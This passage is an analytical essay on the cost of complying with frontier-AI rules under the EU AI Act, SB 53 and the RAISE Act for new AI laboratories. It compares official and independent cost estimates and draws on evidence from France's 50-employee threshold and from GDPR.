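Official EU figures help little because they cover a different part of the Act. The European Commission's November 2025 analysis of the Digital Omnibus repeats an older estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year, but this is the total for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain it, but this requirement also applies only to high-risk systems. The Future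 Society nevertheless used €330,000 for most of its estimate of documentation costs, without adding the yearly maintenance.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation forecast that the AI Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. This is the largest figure in the debate but the least relevant, because the draft it was based on had no compute threshold. CEPS also disputed the group's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, because a company with an existing quality management system avoids much of that cost.

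### Estimates for the United States

The only official American estimate of compliance costs is the Commerce Department's for its 2024 reporting rule, at 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three business groups told the department this was far too low. Against it, Rinehart cites a figure of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. That figure is an outsider's guess, since it comes from the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

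There are good reasons to distrust official estimates of paperwork, which can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The review found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

Rinehart, who writes for AEI, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours the Commerce rule would take in its first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate is below the official figure and Grok's is close to it.

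Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used a similar method on the RAISE bill. The chatbots estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000 and each later year $56,000 to $320,000. The bill he described included regular outside audits, which New York's present law does not. The estimates exclude anything a company has to buy, such as computing power for tests.

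There is even less evidence on what it costs developers to comply with SB 53. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, but not costs to developers. When Anthropic published its framework under the law, it praised SB 53 for "exempting smaller companies from unnecessary regulatory burdens". This is an incumbent's opinion of the law's design and includes no cost estimate.

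Companies' behaviour offers a rough check on these forecasts. Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers would not have signed the EU's Code of Practice if such duties were unworkable. The argument is sound for the three companies they name, which can all afford a safety department, but it is weak evidence about newcomers.

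### Compliance as a share of a newcomer's budget

The next table compares four annual costs with the cost of one training run and with the yearly spending of two hypothetical laboratories. The larger spends $500 million a year, which Thinking Machines could do if it spread its $2 billion over four years. The smaller spends $50 million a year. Each trains one covered model a year.

The last row illustrates costs that the estimates may leave out. In it, a hypothetical newcomer with no safety staff hires ten specialists at $460,000 each, about the highest salary in The Future Society's memo, and spends $400,000 on outside evaluators.

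| Annual cost | Run at 10^25 ($14 million) | Run at 10^26 ($140 million) | Smaller laboratory | Larger laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $56,000 (Rinehart's lowest, later years) | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $562,000 (Rinehart's highest, first year) | 4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| $1.1 million at 10^25, $1.5 million at 10^26 (The Future Society) | 8% | 1.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| $5 million (new safety team) | 36% | 3.6% | 10% | 1% |

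A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations would hardly notice most of these costs. Near the EU threshold, the burden depends on whether a company already employs people who can do the compliance work. Compliance costs a few per cent of its budget if it does, but a tenth of the smaller laboratory's spending if it has to hire them, which is enough to pay for a third of another training run.

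Compliance costs look smaller when compared with a developer's total spending rather than with its final training run alone. Appenzeller and Perault's estimate of research costs implies that a developer whose final run costs $14 million has spent up to $140 million in total. At that upper figure, even the $5 million compliance team adds less than 4%.

For the duties to decide whether a firm enters, they must turn an expected profit into an expected loss. If a founder expects a profit of P before compliance and the duties cost F over the same period, they keep the firm out only when

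0 < P < F

Suppose investors give the larger laboratory a 10% chance of becoming worth $25 billion and plan to spend $2 billion over four years. Ignoring the time value of money, their expected profit is $500 million. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would reduce that by $20 million, to $480 million. Lowering the estimated chance of success from 10% to 9.92% would have the same effect, and nobody can estimate a start-up's chances that precisely.

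If every dollar amount except the cost of compliance is one-tenth as large, the smaller laboratory has a 10% chance of becoming worth $2.5 billion, and its investors expect a profit of $50 million. The same compliance team would reduce that profit by $20 million, equivalent to lowering the chance of success from 10% to 9.2%. Investors might still go ahead, but a founder with slightly worse prospects could fail to raise the money.

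So compliance costs could determine whether a company enters the market if it has a small budget, no safety staff and a model trained with not far above 10^25 FLOP. For a company training above 10^26 FLOP, compliance would have to cost at least ten times The Future Society's estimate to seriously affect that decision, unless the duties also delayed the product or deterred investors.

### France's threshold at 50 employees

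Reviews of regulation, such as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Compliance Burdens* (2022), list barriers to smaller and newer firms among the effects of badly designed rules. The best-known study of a sharp size threshold is about French labour law. In the years it covers, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow a costlier procedure for mass layoffs.

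*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most economies, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but France had a bulge just below 50 employees and a shortage of firms above. From this pattern, the paper estimates that the duties that start at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

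The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, assuming French wages cannot fall freely, and 0.7% with fully flexible wages. Workers lost most and large firms lost something too, while small firms gained. The French threshold therefore protected small firms rather than entrenching large incumbents, but it also kept some productive small firms from growing.

Some of the bulge may come from false reporting. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller gap at 50 employees in social security records than in tax returns, where firms declare their own headcount. Developers in the EU also declare their own compute totals, so those may be falsely reported too.

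The French result only partly applies to AI developers. In the French study, the burden grows with every extra employee, so a firm of 500 still bears it. The duties on AI developers are mostly fixed, so any distortion should be strongest just above the threshold. A French manufacturer can sell the same product with 49 workers as with 50, whereas a developer that gives up a large increase in compute to stay below the threshold may end up with a worse model.

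A revenue threshold should distort growth even less. If a safety framework costs $1 million a year, a developer with $499 million in revenue would lose money by turning away sales worth $2 million in profit to stay below the threshold. The incentive to stay below a threshold is weaker when compliance costs are small relative to the size of a business at that threshold.

The European Commission has recognised this problem in other laws. It called the jump in duties when a company passes 249 employees a "cliff-edge" and wrote that the threshold may lead companies to delay hiring. Its remedy was the small mid-cap category. California's lighter tier serves a similar purpose for developers above 10^26 operations, but the EU's systemic-risk rules have no equivalent.

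Medium-sized employers in the United States seem to spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated this share from records of the jobs people do at each workplace. It averaged 1.34% between 2002 and 2014 and peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees. Smaller workplaces probably escape some rules, and larger ones can spread the work over more employees. A start-up that has just crossed the EU threshold is in a similar position to the medium-sized employers, because it has lost its exemption but doesn't yet have an incumbent's scale.

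### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Critics of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) had already set out how such a law could favour large firms.

In one model of consent rules, a large company offers several online services, and a specialist offers a better version of one of them. The law requires every company to ask its users for consent, which takes each user a little time and effort. A user of the large company consents once for all its services but has to consent again to try the specialist. Some users therefore stay with the worse service, even though the law treats both companies identically. The effect is strongest when the services are free, because the specialist cannot cut its price to make up for the inconvenience.

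Three later studies measured what happened.

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* | 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store, 2016 to 2019 | About a third of apps left, and the entry of new apps fell by half |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* | Venture deals in the EU and the US before and after the law | 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU relative to the US, and 39.6% less money per deal |
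| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), *Privacy and Market Concentration* | Outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites | Use fell 15% within a week, and concentration among suppliers rose 17% |

The app study has the most dramatic result but a weaker design than the venture study. The law covered nearly every app sold in Europe, leaving no obvious unaffected group for comparison, so the result depends heavily on timing. The venture study uses the United States as a comparison group, but other differences between the two markets in 2018 could have affected its estimates. It found the largest declines among young companies, which is consistent with the burden argument. In the third study, websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google, but most of that change had disappeared by the end of 2018.

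The GDPR results are a poor guide to the effects of a high compute threshold. GDPR applied to almost any business that handled personal data, including two-person app companies, whereas an AI company that small is very unlikely to train a model above 10^25 operations. GDPR is more comparable to the EU's lower tier, which starts at about 10^23 operations and imposes documentation and copyright duties. It is also a reasonable warning about proposals to give every AI company the same duties.

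Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's mechanism applies to AI in one respect. A company can use the same safety framework for several models, much as a large company can use one consent for several services. If a framework costs $1 million a year and each model needs another $500,000 of testing, an incumbent with eight models pays $625,000 per model, while a newcomer with one pays $1.5 million. A threshold removes this disadvantage only for newcomers below it.

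### Costs that the estimates leave out

As with the 2026 federal reviews, delay could easily cost more than all the paperwork. The larger laboratory spends $9.6 million a week and the smaller one nearly $1 million, which is about The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a model at 10^25 FLOP. If a launch were delayed a month for outside evaluation, the smaller laboratory would spend about another $4 million before its first sale, though its researchers could start on the next model. Neither the EU Act nor the state laws make a developer wait for official approval, so the delay depends mostly on how early the developer begins testing and whether it can find evaluators.

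The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. As EU enforcement began, Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) told providers that the rules were still evolving. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others listed choices California still had to make, including how detailed safety frameworks should be. Even a specialist summary can mislead. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) states that neither the California nor the New York law "is scoped to apply to small developers". That is true of the heavier duties, but a small developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations still has the basic ones.

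A start-up that wants legal certainty has to pay for advice. Assuming 300 hours from an outside law firm at $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $300,000, more than Rinehart's lowest estimate for first-year compliance with the RAISE Act. Small firms also tend to pay more per hour. For California privacy rules, Rinehart compared the official in-house rate of $56.40 an hour with $148 for an outside cybersecurity consultant. The higher rate raises the cost of a 120-hour risk assessment from $6,768 to $17,760.

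A company needs more advice when it must comply with several laws. Deadlines for reporting incidents differ even among the states, and CSIS found that the EU's Code of Practice sets its own deadlines based on the severity of the incident.

Disclosure can also create risks beyond the time it takes to write a document. ZwillGen, a law firm, advised developers under SB 53 that their lawyers would have to decide which safety procedures and test results they could withhold. A wrong decision could reveal useful details to a rival or leave out something the law requires. But California requires only large developers to publish safety frameworks, and newcomers can read them for free. A start-up writing its first policy can borrow the structure from a dozen existing ones instead of paying a consultant to design one.

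Customers and advisers can lead exempt businesses to comply anyway. When SB 53 passed, the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight recommended in *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) that businesses below the threshold build the law's duties into their compliance programmes, because it expected the threshold to fall. Law firms have a financial interest in such advice because they sell compliance work, but a cautious board may still follow it. A start-up that did so would bear some of the compliance costs without being legally required to comply.

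Buyers have more power than lawyers to insist on audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside audits even without a government mandate. Miles Brundage founded the institute, AVERI, which has raised $7.5 million to promote such audits. If a bank asked every supplier for the audit that Illinois will require of large developers, a start-up with a model trained with 10^24 operations would have to pay for one or lose the sale. The audit could also help the start-up, which has no long record of reliability to show buyers.

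There is no good evidence yet on how often customers ask for this. After GDPR, websites were responsible for what their suppliers did with personal data, and many kept Google and dropped smaller suppliers. The AI Act gives a bank less reason to drop smaller suppliers, because most systemic-risk duties stay with the model's developer. A buyer might still prefer a supplier it recognises, particularly in the months after a well-publicised fine.
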